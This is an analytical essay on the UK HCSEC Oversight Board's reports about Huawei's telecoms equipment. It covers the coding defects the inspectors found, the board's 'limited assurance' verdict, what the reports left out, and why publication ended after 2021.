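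The NCSC thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The reason may have been more innocent, for example that someone wanted newer code to compile on a system that lacked the safe functions. A person reading the source code could easily have mistaken these calls for safe ones. The inspectors avoided this mistake in their figures by counting the calls in the binary, after macro expansion.

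The inspectors also found that developers had inappropriately switched off warnings from tools that check code for mistakes, and had often mixed up types of number in calculations meant to keep data within its bounds. The centre examined the base station again in 2019, along with a broadband product. Huawei had fixed most of the specific problems from earlier reports, but the inspectors again found poor coding and breaches of the company's own rules.

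### An old operating system and a query in Shanghai

In September 2017 NCSC officials and staff from the centre and the operators visited Huawei in Shenzhen to discuss the source code. While reviewing the work there, the NCSC noticed that Huawei did not properly control all the software it took from other companies. The most worrying case was a real-time operating system, the software that runs a device's other programs and makes sure they respond on time. The board did not name it, but described it as well known and widely used.

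The operating system's supplier was going to end mainstream support in 2020, although Huawei intended some products that used it to last well beyond that. The design was also old. Modern operating systems usually give each program its own area of memory and limit what it can do. In this one, all programs shared a single memory space and ran as the same user, so an attacker who broke into one could take over everything else running on the same copy of the system.

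Huawei bought extended support, which would provide fixes for new flaws but couldn't change the design. It could instead move products to its own Linux-based operating system, but the NCSC had too little evidence to judge how well Huawei had built this system or would maintain it. Programs written for the old shared memory might also malfunction under stricter rules, and some boards lacked the processing power or memory for the change. By December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected boards.

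The NCSC also wanted to know whether Huawei managed its other components any better. In June 2018, on an extra day after the board's meeting in Shanghai, Huawei presented its process for managing components and some high-level evidence that its staff followed it. The NCSC then picked OpenSSL, and engineers queried Huawei's live development database about it. The results showed that Huawei allowed its developers to use what the NCSC considered an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some that were unsupported and some with known vulnerabilities.

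Huawei had said in a public 2013 paper that a central repository let it manage such components throughout their lives. The query was only a spot check on one component, but it is strong evidence that the process did not work as described. The NCSC chose the component after the presentation, so Huawei had little opportunity to improve the results beforehand. The results also fit what the inspectors later found in the base station.

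### The fixed-access flaws and their repair

In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in some fixed-access products, which connect homes and offices to an operator's network. The flaws were in the code that interprets messages arriving from users. That code was particularly poor, and the products ran on an old operating system without modern defences, which made the flaws more dangerous. Operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. The board did not describe the action. It wrote that, as far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

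Huawei repaired the flaws within the agreed time. But while making the repair, its developers added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. The NCSC thought this showed a complete lack of security awareness. It had also told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code from scratch and redesign the product's security. Huawei changed a significant amount of the code but did not fully rewrite it, and by the time of the 2020 report the two sides had not agreed a date for finishing the rewrite. Huawei committed to completing the redesign by June 2020. It rewrote more of the code that year, and the centre examined it again.

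In the fixed-access products, poor code and an outdated operating system led to flaws serious enough to force operators to act. The base station study found the same weaknesses, so the untidy code and old libraries it reported are more than matters of style. One of the fixed-access products had also gone through Huawei's programme to improve its engineering, so the NCSC could not treat the problem as left over from before the reforms.

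The centre normally reported flaws to everyone at once. When a flaw was of national significance, however, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that the British side could assess the danger and protect networks first. The board recorded that the centre had done this in 2019, but did not link the delay to a particular product.

### More flaws, or better searching

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many had a high impact. They included memory overflows in publicly accessible parts of the equipment, flaws that could let a message stop equipment from working, weak encryption and default passwords.

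The rise in reported flaws does not by itself show that Huawei's products were getting worse, because the number also depends on how good the inspectors are at finding flaws. Product evaluations rose by only 8 per cent in 2019, so extra inspections can't explain much of the increase. The NCSC attributed it to the centre's growing effectiveness and to a few especially badly written components. It did not think that quality had declined further, though it saw no marked improvement either. Outsiders couldn't check this explanation, because the board published neither exact totals nor how long the inspectors had spent. The base station study is better evidence about quality, because the inspectors examined two versions of one product for the same faults.

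In *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones called the board's phrase "several hundred vulnerabilities and issues" meaningless, because it could describe one minor vulnerability and several hundred spelling mistakes. He complained that the board had not given the number of flaws found per unit of effort, compared its findings with earlier years or classified the flaws by seriousness. He also suggested checking how many of the centre's discoveries other people had reported independently, which would give some indication of how good its inspectors were.

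Some of Jones's criticism is unfair. The board wrote that the 2018 total was broadly in line with previous years, allowing for the larger number of inspections, and that many of the flaws had a high impact. Jones also saw the macro as an attempt to gain credibility with hackers, but it was one of the few pieces of evidence in the report that any C programmer could assess independently. He was right, though, that readers could learn very little from the totals.

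His most important objection was that the board did not compare Huawei with other manufacturers, such as the American company Cisco. The scoring scheme for choosing products would have worked for any manufacturer, but the centre inspected only Huawei's products. The NCSC measured Huawei against the company's own coding rules and "industry good practice", but published no figures on how closely the rest of the industry followed that practice. The lack of a comparison does not undermine the findings about Huawei, because leaving a flaw from 2006 in a base station is bad engineering even if other manufacturers do the same. But an operator could not tell from those findings whether another supplier's equipment would be safer.

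## What the board meant by limited assurance

Each year the board used the inspectors' findings to advise the National Security Adviser. From 2018 it said it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks from Huawei's equipment. It gave no scale of assurance levels, so readers must infer what "limited" meant from the board's wording and reasons.

The board stated its verdict most fully in 2019 and 2020, when it said it could give only limited assurance that all risks to national security from Huawei's part in critical networks "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term". Mitigating such a risk could mean, for example, repairing flaws or designing a network so that attackers can't reach them. Limited assurance therefore meant that the board was only partly confident that Britain could keep the risk down over the years.

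In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board made this less clear by also describing the verdict as a judgement on whether the centre could keep supplying "security relevant artefacts", meaning evidence such as inspection reports. That description is hard to reconcile with the board's praise for the centre's work. A few lines later, the board explained more clearly that Huawei's way of developing and supporting software made long-term risk management difficult, and that the board had seen nothing to suggest Huawei could fix this.

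### How the wording changed

| Report | The board's overall statement about the risks |
|---|---|
| 2015, 2016, 2017 | The centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks "have been sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance that all risks "have been sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2019, 2020 | Only limited assurance that all risks "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term" |
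| 2021 | None |

The verdict in the HCSEC Oversight Board's first report combined two judgements, so readers could take it as approval of the centre or as a statement that the risks were under control. The board repeated the verdict in 2016 and gave the National Security Adviser the same conclusion in July 2017.

In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the centre had done the technical work the NCSC required, but that the board could give only limited assurance about the risks. This was mainly because nobody could trace the source code in Banbury through to the programs in British networks. The board's chair, Ciaran Martin, had already written to the National Security Adviser about this in February. The board said the limit would apply until the work on binary equivalence was complete.

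By 2019 the NCSC was basing the verdict on "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and the lack of a credible plan to fix them. The board had also raised its standard. It wanted sustained evidence of improvement across several versions of several products, so a single good build would not be enough. It noted that Huawei had been making strongly worded commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement.

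The board had given Huawei a fairly modest test. In September 2018 it asked for a plan to repair one product, and the product eventually chosen was the 4G base station. The deadline was 19 October, later extended by a week. The document Huawei produced mostly analysed the security of the base station's functions and described the company's existing processes. After four more weeks the NCSC and the operators saw no substantive progress. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering, but the NCSC regarded this as an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not specified.

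A year later, the NCSC still had no credible plan from Huawei. The HCSEC Oversight Board changed its description of Huawei's progress from "no material progress" to "limited progress" but kept the level of assurance the same.

### What the verdict did not mean

In 2019 the board wrote that its verdict of limited assurance was no comment on the security of British networks "today", which was a matter for the operators, the regulator Ofcom, the NCSC and the government department responsible for telecoms. It also said its report did not suggest that the networks were more vulnerable than a year earlier. Most operators had designed their networks so that attackers would struggle to reach equipment that did not face the public.

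Yet the same report said Huawei's approach to software brought "significantly increased risk" to operators. Both statements can be true if most of the flaws already existed, because finding a flaw doesn't create it and helps operators guard against it. But some risks grow with time, such as those from an operating system that is losing its supplier's support. The board's disclaimer means that it had not judged whether the networks were safe.

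The board had also not found a backdoor, which is a deliberately built hidden way into a system. *UK Report*, a story on the computing news site Tom's Hardware, carried a headline that Huawei's software "could be" backdoored without notice. That was a fair inference, because the inspectors could not link the source code to the software running on the network. But a hurried reader could easily mistake this possibility, which the inspectors could not rule out, for something they had found.

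The verdict was not a criticism of the centre either, and the board said in 2019 that the risks were not due to the centre's staff or capabilities. The 2018 report is confusing because it applies the phrase "of sufficient scope and quality" to both current and long-term assurance. The board concluded that the centre was providing technical assurance of that standard for the current stage, but the NCSC was less confident that it and the centre could do so in the long term.

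Accountants use "limited assurance" in another sense. ISAE 3000, the standard Ernst & Young followed when auditing the centre's independence, allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a set of controls worked. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only whether anything they saw suggests a problem. Limited assurance from an accountant is therefore often mildly reassuring, whereas the board used the phrase as a warning, after years of inspections that had found many problems.

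In the 2020 report, Ernst & Young concluded that the centre's controls were suitably designed to provide "reasonable assurance" of meeting their objectives, while the board gave only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment. These conclusions do not conflict, because the auditors were concerned with the centre's independence and the board with national security. But the board's first report had also used "reasonable assurance", in its everyday sense, to describe what the government and Huawei set out to provide in 2010. Their aim was to give confidence that the company's involvement posed no threat, and the board's limited assurance fell short of that.

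### Why known defects were easier to manage

The NCSC argued in 2019 that even limited assurance was possible only because people in Britain understood the defects fairly well. That understanding came from the centre's years of taking apart the products in British networks. As a last resort, the NCSC could use it to tell Huawei what to repair in each product, outside the company's normal development process, and so reduce the risk to a more reasonable level. This would be difficult and unsustainable, and some repairs would require new hardware. The 2020 report records one such case in 2019, presumably the fixed-access products.

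On this reasoning, a product with many known defects can deserve more confidence than one that nobody has examined. But the inspectors' knowledge was specific to particular products and versions. Huawei's practices varied between its product groups, so the NCSC could not assume that findings about one product applied to another. Huawei was also promising to change how it developed software, and the NCSC could not predict how it would build future products. Even a real improvement would have made some of the inspectors' knowledge outdated.

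The NCSC therefore thought that products the centre had not examined were highly likely to have new problems. It also expected major new software releases for existing equipment to be harder to manage. The board did not extend its limited assurance to future products, and advised that their risks would be difficult to manage until Huawei had fixed its processes.

American sanctions made this worse. In late 2019, the centre began to analyse products in which Huawei had replaced American components. Early signs were that these products would take more work on the hardware, which might limit how many products the centre could analyse and so how many Britain could use.

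### The missing phrase in 2021

In its last published report, the HCSEC Oversight Board neither used the phrase "limited assurance" nor replaced it with another overall verdict on the risks. Its general conclusion was about the centre, which it called effective, independent and still essential. The National Security Adviser was still supposed to tell ministers whether the risks were being well managed, but the board did not say directly whether they were.

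Although the report dropped the phrase, it still described the defects as serious and systematic, and found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products during 2020. The NCSC had previously offered "limited technical assurance in the security risk management of Huawei equipment". It now expected to offer "improved technical assurance" in this area if the Telecommunications (Security) Bill worked as intended. This forecast implies that the existing assurance was still limited, and it depended on a new law rather than on better engineering at Huawei.

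Huawei emphasised the better news. Its statement, quoted in *The good, the bad and the unclear*, an article in the trade publication Total Telecom, highlighted the Oversight Board's words "sustained progress", "considerable progress" and "remarkable". The board used these words about repairs to particular faults. It called the progress on circuit boards running the old operating system remarkable. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17 per cent of these circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent in 2020. A further 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25 per cent. That was a considerable achievement during a pandemic, but it was little evidence of whether Huawei would manage its next operating system any better.

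### What the early verdicts were worth

In at least the first two years when the board wrote that the risks "have been sufficiently mitigated", Huawei was sending the inspectors only part of its source code. This casts doubt on the favourable verdicts but doesn't make them worthless, because the inspectors also tested the equipment itself. In 2015 they found three problems that required action on operators' live systems. The board admitted in 2016 that Huawei's code was still below industry good practice and that complex British networks had created an "assurance gap". GCHQ called the centre's assurance appropriate only for "the current stage" and said that many areas needed more work.

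The overall verdict was still stronger than the evidence supported. The board does not seem to have realised how much code was missing. In 2016 it wrote that the inspectors' tools were extracting the relevant code from a "massive oversubscription" of code. Two years later it reported that every redelivered package contained more code than the original. Huawei may have been sending a lot of irrelevant code while leaving out some that mattered.

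The best reason to doubt the early verdicts is that the board lowered its assurance just as its evidence was improving. By July 2018 the inspectors had more complete code and, for the first time, a product they could rebuild. If this evidence supported only limited assurance, the weaker evidence of 2015 can hardly have supported more. The NCSC had found one new reason for caution, the ageing operating system, but the centre had been unable since it opened to match the code it inspected to the code running in the networks.

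In 2019 the board described the change as a decision to "reduce the level of assurance compared to previous years". The earlier level had probably been too high, though this wording suggests it was right at the time. According to the 2018 report, the 2017 report had already described the problems that limited the board's assurance. Anyone who read only the 2017 report's conclusion would have missed them.

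### Whether finding defects showed that the model worked

The NCSC told the board in 2019 and 2020 that the discovery of the defects was "an indication of the model working properly". It used "the model" to mean the whole British strategy, including the centre's inspections and the board's oversight. The argument is partly right, since the discoveries show that the centre could find flaws.

The claim is weaker when applied to the whole strategy, because the board had treated the opposite result as a success too. Until 2017 it reported that the centre was effective and the risks sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 it reported that the strategy's "proper functioning" had exposed areas of concern. If both reassuring and alarming results count as signs that the strategy works, neither is much evidence that it does.

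An attack through a serious flaw that the inspectors had missed in a recently examined product would clearly have counted against the centre. The NCSC knew of no British attack using the vulnerabilities the centre had found, but that does not show whether attackers had used flaws it had not found. The NCSC could also have tested the inspectors by planting flaws in some code and counting how many they caught, but its published reviews of the centre do not mention any such test.

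The board's reports already contained other evidence against the model. The strategy was supposed to get problems fixed as well as found, yet in 2019 Huawei still lacked the control over source code and build tools that GCHQ had first demanded in 2010. The centre had seen a marked reduction in basic errors by 2016, but in 2019 the NCSC reported little improvement in the code Huawei was delivering.

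The NCSC had also written in 2018 that the model was "predicated on" good engineering at Huawei, but in 2019 it wrote that Huawei did not meet this basic expectation. It would have been more accurate to say that the inspections were good at exposing bad engineering but much less effective at getting Huawei to change it.

### What the evidence showed about Chinese state interference

The board addressed Chinese state interference in a single sentence, which it printed in both 2019 and 2020. It wrote that the NCSC did not believe such interference had caused the defects identified. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and poor security habits.

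The published evidence fits that explanation. The defects were basic and widespread, and many broke Huawei's own rules. A saboteur would have little reason to put dozens of copies of the same encryption library in a base station, or to leave in publicly documented flaws.

But inspectors can rarely tell from a flaw whether someone meant to put it there. A skilled saboteur would try to make it look like a mistake, which is easier in badly written code. The NCSC's statement also applied only to the defects that the centre had found. The centre could not be sure that the code it inspected was the code in use, except in the few builds for which it had verified binary equivalence. The NCSC may have had secret intelligence about Huawei that supported its belief, but the board did not publish any.

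The Strategist's *Huawei*, an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, took the first four reports as evidence that it is very difficult to make sure products won't be used for spying. That seems right, and the NCSC's statement doesn't contradict it. The NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the defects, and a government that wanted to spy could use an accidental defect as well as a deliberate one.

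## What the reports disclosed, what they left out and why publication stopped

The HCSEC Oversight Board's reports had no secret annex. The board, which was chaired by an intelligence official, wrote in 2015 that it had found no need for one and that the published text was its "full analysis and assessment". It made the same statement in 2016 and in every report from 2018 to 2021. The 2018 statement also covers the 2017 report, because it begins "As with last year's report".

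The HCSEC Oversight Board vouched for the completeness of its conclusions, but it did not publish all the evidence behind them. The inspectors' reports on particular products went only to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei. Under the terms of reference, the full versions of Ernst & Young's audit and the NCSC's yearly review of the centre were confidential. In 2018 the board reported that it had written to the National Security Adviser about Huawei's handling of critical components, but it did not publish the letter. Its two detailed examples about the base station in 2019 came from a much longer study, which it did not publish either.

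Even so, anyone could read the whole report, although the terms of reference entitled Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee only to a summary of the key points.

### What the board would and would not describe

| Subject | What the board published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | "Several hundred" vulnerabilities and issues in 2018, significantly more in 2019 | Exact totals |
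| Types of flaw | Memory overflows, weak encryption, default passwords and others | Which products had them |
| 4G base station | The product's name, the OpenSSL versions in it, counts of unsafe calls, two patterns of faulty code | Which releases of the software the centre had compared |
| Ageing operating system | Its design, the end of its support, the share of circuit boards dealt with | Its name, its supplier, the number of circuit boards |
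| Fixed-access flaws of 2019 | The general cause and the kind of equipment | How an attack would work, what operators did about it |
| Text-message system | The type of product, and that an operator was using it | The operator |

The board never published a rule for deciding what to leave out, but it mostly described how Huawei built its software and withheld exploitable detail, meaning information specific enough to help someone attack a system still in use. Naming the types of flaw gave away little of this detail. For example, reading that some Huawei products had default passwords would help an attacker very little, since most attackers would try default passwords anyway.

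In September 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed a weakness that was still mostly unrepaired. It reported how little progress Huawei and the operators had made in dealing with the circuit boards that ran the ageing operating system, and wrote that this left the country "exposed to risk". Attackers could learn from this that the weakness was still widespread, but not where the circuit boards were or how to reach them.

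The OpenSSL findings are harder to fit to the rule. The HCSEC Oversight Board named the base station, listed versions of the library ranging from 0.9.6 to 1.0.2k, and wrote that the newer software appeared to be open to ten published vulnerabilities. An attacker could have looked up the known flaws in those versions and tried them one by one. But the board did not identify the ten, and anyone who obtained the software could have found the old copies with a scanner. The board probably judged that these details would save a capable attacker little work. If so, it was withholding only what an attacker would struggle to find independently, rather than everything that might be useful.

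The code patterns pass this test easily because they show a kind of mistake without revealing where in the product it occurs. The board introduced them with the words "of the form", so the names in them may not be real either.

Of the details the board withheld, the operating system's name is the hardest to explain on security grounds. In 2018 the board referred only to third-party software. In 2019 it disclosed that this was a well-known real-time operating system and described its design. In 2020 it added that American sanctions had probably made it harder for Huawei to get support for it, which suggests a supplier with American ties. By then specialists could probably guess the name, and anyone with the equipment could check it, so withholding it did little for security. The board may have had a commercial reason. Unlike OpenSSL, which is free software, the operating system belonged to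 a company that had a contract with Huawei and no seat on the board.

Commercial reasons would also explain why the board said so little about individual operators. Its first report listed Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky as Huawei customers but did not link them to particular flaws. In 2018 the board reported that an operator had installed a system for handling text messages despite problems with the system's evaluation, and had not yet upgraded it to a version the centre could evaluate. Attackers could learn from this that one of a handful of British networks was running a system the centre had not been able to check, but the operator's customers could not find out whether the network was theirs.

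The board disclosed least about the most serious flaws. It never described the three problems that required action on operators' live systems in 2015, or the individual fixed-access flaws of 2019. In 2021 it reported that Huawei had repaired all of the fixed-access flaws, but still did not describe them. It may have withheld the details to protect networks abroad, because a year earlier it had confirmed the repairs only for Britain. Without those details, readers could not judge how serious the danger had been.

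### Who learned of a flaw, and when

From 2012 the centre reported the flaws it found to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, so that the operators could protect their networks while Huawei worked on a fix. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer first, and everyone else once a fix is ready.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2016 report described how Huawei also helped to warn operators about flaws. When the centre found a flaw while inspecting one operator's equipment, it reported the flaw, and Huawei's incident response team in Shenzhen worked out which other British operators had the same problem and warned them. The team agreed its notices with the centre before releasing them. The arrangement was practical because Huawei knew what it had sold to whom, but it meant that some operators depended on the manufacturer to tell them about its own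 mistakes. The board had reported in 2015 that relations between the centre and this team were sometimes tense, but that this had not harmed the security of British networks. A year later it judged the relationship effective.

The centre made an exception for flaws of national significance. In 2019, it at first withheld the full details of one such flaw from Huawei. The HCSEC Oversight Board called such cases rare and did not disclose how long the delay lasted. The fixed-access flaws are the most likely candidates, because they caused an emergency for operators that year.

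Only Huawei could repair its code, so withholding the details delayed the repair, including for its customers in other countries. Withholding them also meant that fewer people knew about the flaw while British networks were still open to attack. This would be an important benefit if the NCSC feared that Huawei might leak the details or that the Chinese government might learn of the flaw through the company. The board mentioned neither fear. Its Huawei members agreed to the text, which said that the centre had kept information from their own company.

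In another case, Huawei got time to respond to criticism before the government saw it. After the board asked for the comparison of two versions of the base station in June 2018, the centre delayed giving its report to the NCSC so that Huawei could prepare an improvement plan. The NCSC asked for the report at the board's September meeting because Huawei was making too little progress. The delay was short, and the report concerned general quality rather than an urgent danger.

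The public learned of the centre's findings last, about three to nine months after the end of the year each report covered. The delay gave Huawei and the operators time to fix problems, though the board never cited this as a reason for it.

### Why the board published technical detail

The board published more than it first intended. In 2016 it included extra technical detail, which it called exceptional and justified as marking the fifth year of the government's programme for managing the risks from Huawei. It also went outside its remit that year to report that Huawei's code was below industry good practice. It described such matters as ones that it and Huawei had "agreed to report on exceptionally", so its first published criticism of Huawei's engineering had the company's consent.

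In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that it meant to publish detailed technical assessments "only periodically and when issues specifically warrant it". But it found that the issues warranted publication every year from 2016 to 2020.

By 2019 the board considered the detail necessary to "explain and substantiate" its decision to lower the level of assurance, and to help operators without a seat on the board understand the risks in their networks. It repeated both reasons in 2020, when it left the level unchanged.

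The need to justify the verdict explains the disclosure better than the wish to help operators does. The board was telling the public that it had only limited confidence in a large manufacturer's equipment. If it had given no evidence, Huawei could have dismissed the verdict as politics, and outsiders could not have judged who was right. The board could have given operators the OpenSSL figures privately, since its secretariat already sent regular updates to operators without a seat on the board, and the centre sent operators its findings about their own equipment.

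*UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a note by the American law firm Skadden, called the Oversight Board's 2019 report the most detailed public expression of concern about vulnerabilities in Huawei products by any national government up to then.

The last published report, in 2021, was much less detailed than those of 2019 and 2020, which had included a separate section of supporting technical evidence. It listed subjects that the board had discussed with Huawei in previous years, such as code quality and component management, and said that there had been no overall improvement. The board gave almost no evidence for this, although the centre had completed a report on software quality during the year, so readers had to trust the board's judgement. The omission is consistent with the reason the board gave in 2019 for including the evidence, because the 2021 report no longer stated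 a level of assurance and so had no verdict to substantiate.

### What could stop the board from publishing

The terms of reference made all information received through the board's work confidential. Members and outside parties could not copy or disclose it without its owner's written permission. The terms made exceptions for information that was already public, that the recipient already held or had obtained elsewhere without a duty of confidence, or that a court or the law required the recipient to disclose. They made no general exception for the public interest, so an executive from BT or Vodafone who thought the board was hiding a danger could not simply have told the press.

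On the natural reading, Huawei could use the clause to stop a member from disclosing its information, but not to stop the National Security Adviser from releasing a report. The clause applied "without prejudice" to the paragraph on reporting, which put the Adviser in charge of distributing the reports. Without that qualification, the clause could have given Huawei great power over the annual reports, since much of the information in them was about Huawei's own code.

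Huawei could still ask for omissions, though it could not insist on them. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that it would "continue to take into account" Huawei's claims that particular matters were commercially sensitive or unrelated to British cyber security when it reported on the company's progress. The word "continue" suggests that Huawei had already made such claims. The board promised to give them due regard as long as it could still meet its duty to report on the risks. The 2019 report was critical of Huawei, but the board did not disclose which requests it had accepted. It could therefore have left things out at Huawei's request and still truthfully written that there was no secret annex.

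The National Security Adviser had the strongest control over disclosure and decided who received each report. Officials would classify the reports according to their sensitivity, and the terms of reference did not require publication. Each page of the reports from 2019 to 2021 also carried a notice that the contents were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request documents from public bodies. The government therefore published the reports by choice and could stop without breaking or changing any of the board's rules.

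### How publication ended

The board's seventh report, from June 2021, was the last it published, but the board gave no hint of this at the time. It wrote that it would continue to oversee the centre's independence, and Ernst & Young's appointment as auditor already ran into 2022.

In 2023 the Telegraph reported that Nadine Dorries, a former culture secretary, had decided to withhold the annual report. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* and a news item in Total Telecom repeated the story, but both credited the Telegraph and added no evidence, so the three articles count as one source. Some of their background is also wrong. City AM dated the board's oversight to 2010, when only the centre existed.

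The claim about Dorries is plausible. She took charge of the department responsible for telecoms policy in September 2021, a few months after the last report. But under the terms of reference, the decision belonged to the National Security Adviser. If the claim is true, either the Adviser followed her wishes or the government had changed its procedure, and it is unclear from either retelling which happened.

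They did not give her reasons either. City AM quoted a suggestion that former ministers had "let Huawei off the hook", and reported that Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had asked why the reports were not being published. Huawei declined to comment, and the department by then responsible for telecoms policy did not immediately respond.

Publication may have stopped for reasons other than leniency. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027, and the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products. In its 2021 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board expected operators to send the centre far fewer new products as a result. It also expected the Telecommunications (Security) Bill to give the government another way to deal with the defects. Ministers may have concluded that a yearly public report on a departing supplier had served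 its purpose.

That would explain a shorter report better than it explains publishing none. Huawei's equipment was going to stay in British networks for years, and in the same report the board called the centre an essential part of managing the risk. It also wrote that the ageing operating system still posed "a national-scale risk". Without an eighth report, the public could not learn whether Huawei and the operators had dealt with the last quarter of the affected circuit boards. It also could not learn whether Huawei had kept its promise to deliver binary equivalence for all official releases from December 2020, or whether the NCSC had regained full freedom to choose which products the centre inspected.

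The board seems to have closed since then. *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, an article on the telecoms news site TelcoTitans, reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said a committee of NCSC and industry experts was no longer examining the risks in Huawei's equipment. The department did not exist before February 2023, so the statement can't be older than that. The description fits the board, except that the board did not itself examine equipment.

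The department's statement does not establish what happened to the inspectors. City AM reported in 2023 that work was continuing in Banbury, but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing annual reports. The department described the committee's replacement as "stronger departmental governance arrangements". They may well be stronger, since a department can supervise inspectors strictly without publishing anything. But outsiders cannot judge how well they work as they could with the old board, which included two operators and published its criticisms along with some of the evidence.

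## Why readers believed the reports and what followed from them

Hardly any reader of the board's reports could check them, because Huawei's source code stayed in a secure building in Banbury and the inspectors' findings on particular products were confidential. Yet politicians, lawyers and Huawei itself mostly treated the findings as true. A report is credible, as the word is used here, if someone without access to the evidence has good reason to believe it. Being believed does not by itself make a report credible, since people often believe things for poor reasons.

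### Reasons to believe the criticism

The argument that the reports were credible rests on six claims:

1. The inspectors had deep access to Huawei's code, equipment and engineers.
2. They had shown that they could find flaws.
3. The government had backed the scheme, so it had little to gain from announcing that Huawei's engineering was poor.
4. The board agreed its reports unanimously, although some of its members worked for Huawei.
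5. The board published details that experts could assess.
6. It reported every year, so readers could compare each report with the last.

Until 2017, Huawei sent the inspectors only part of its source code. This gap weakens their critical findings less than it would weaken favourable ones, because missing code can hide flaws but cannot explain the roughly 1,200 unsafe calls that the inspectors counted in a base station's binary.

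Outsiders had only the NCSC's assurance that the inspectors were generally competent. Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, imagined that many of them were recent graduates repeating their course work, and wrote that in Huawei's place he would probably ignore them too. A commenter who had been through several such evaluations in North America replied that the evaluators there were seasoned engineers. Neither had any evidence about the staff in Banbury. Huawei's reaction is more informative, because the company could read its own code and had a strong reason to expose any mistake by the inspectors. It had rejected the centre's 2016 report on its build process, but the HCSEC Oversight Board recorded in 2019 that the company now accepted the criticism of its software engineering.

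The government had mixed interests in the result. It had set up the scheme in 2010 and defended it to Parliament in 2013, so bad news was awkward. But most of the blame fell on Huawei, the NCSC could present each discovery as a success, and a long list of defects made the centre look necessary. However, the NCSC was telling Britain's allies at the time that it could manage the risk from Huawei, and the reports made that claim harder to make.

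Jones also wondered whether the centre existed to find flaws that GCHQ could use for spying. GCHQ is an intelligence agency, so the conflict of interest is real. But the centre normally sent its findings to Huawei for repair, which GCHQ would be unlikely to want for flaws it hoped to exploit. Outsiders can't rule out that the centre withheld a few. If it did, the board understated the number of flaws, and its criticism of Huawei was too mild.

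The board's unanimity is weaker evidence for the findings than it seems, because GCHQ had the final say and Huawei's members could not have blocked a critical report. They may have accepted the text to protect the company's British sales. But they did not record any dissent, and Huawei did not dispute the findings in public, though both could have. This is probably the best reason an outsider had to believe the reports.

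The technical detail helped mainly because Huawei could check and dispute it. Programmers could follow the published macros, but most of them could not confirm, as Huawei could, that the macros were in its code. If the NCSC's published counts of library copies and unsafe calls, some of them rounded, had been badly wrong, Huawei could easily have embarrassed the agency.

The same agency supplied the technical assessment for all seven yearly reports, so they don't count as seven independent assessments. They were valuable because readers could hold the board to its earlier forecasts. In 2019, for example, the board reported that work on repeatable builds had fallen behind the board's forecast, although a board concerned only with its reputation could have stopped mentioning the subject.

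### American pressure as a rival explanation

The board published its harshest report while the United States was pressing its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Computer Weekly's *Huawei making no progress on addressing security concerns* (2019) described thinly veiled threats by Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, that countries using Huawei's equipment might lose military and intelligence cooperation. The board may have made its criticism harsher to please the US government.

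The timing fits this explanation badly. The board's chair, Ciaran Martin, had warned the National Security Adviser about the limits of assurance in February 2018, and the inability to match source code to installed software went back to 2011. In February 2019, weeks before the harshest report, Martin insisted at a conference in Brussels that Britain could handle the risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ciaran Martin, UK's cybersecurity chief, rebuffs US on Huawei risk*. The report also included the NCSC's view that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects, which did little to help a government that was warning its allies about Chinese espionage.

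In January 2021, less than five months after leaving the NCSC, Martin told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that he had never felt "under any real pressure to change the judgment" (*Oral evidence*, 2021). He was talking about the NCSC's advice on 5G, not the board's reports, and few officials would admit to having given way. His remarks in Brussels, made when the pressure was at its height, are better evidence.

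American pressure may still have affected the tone of the reports or encouraged the board to publish more, but it cannot explain the defects, which Huawei acknowledged.

### Whether good news would have been as credible

If the board had instead reported that Huawei's products were well made, everyone on it would have benefited. Huawei would have gained a recommendation, BT and Vodafone would have gained reassurance about equipment they had already bought, and the NCSC could have said that its strategy was working. Readers would then have learned very little from the board's unanimous agreement. Huawei would have had no reason to correct an error in its own favour, and the inspectors might have missed flaws in code they had not seen.

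This problem arose in the board's early reports. Their favourable verdicts were based partly on incomplete source code, and readers had no way to notice.

The board would have had to publish evidence about the search as well as its result to make a favourable verdict believable. It could have reported how much of each product the inspectors examined, how long they took, and what share of deliberately planted flaws they caught. It published the number of evaluations each year, but very little else of this kind.

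Good news is somewhat more credible from a board with a history of publishing bad news. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that Huawei had effectively repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020. This was easier to believe because the same report found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products.

### How readers responded

Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) was conciliatory and selective. The company said it understood the concerns and took them very seriously. It quoted the board's remark that British oversight was "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world", and repeated the NCSC's argument that finding the defects showed the oversight model was working. It also said the level of assurance was essentially the same as in 2018, but did not mention that this level was "limited".

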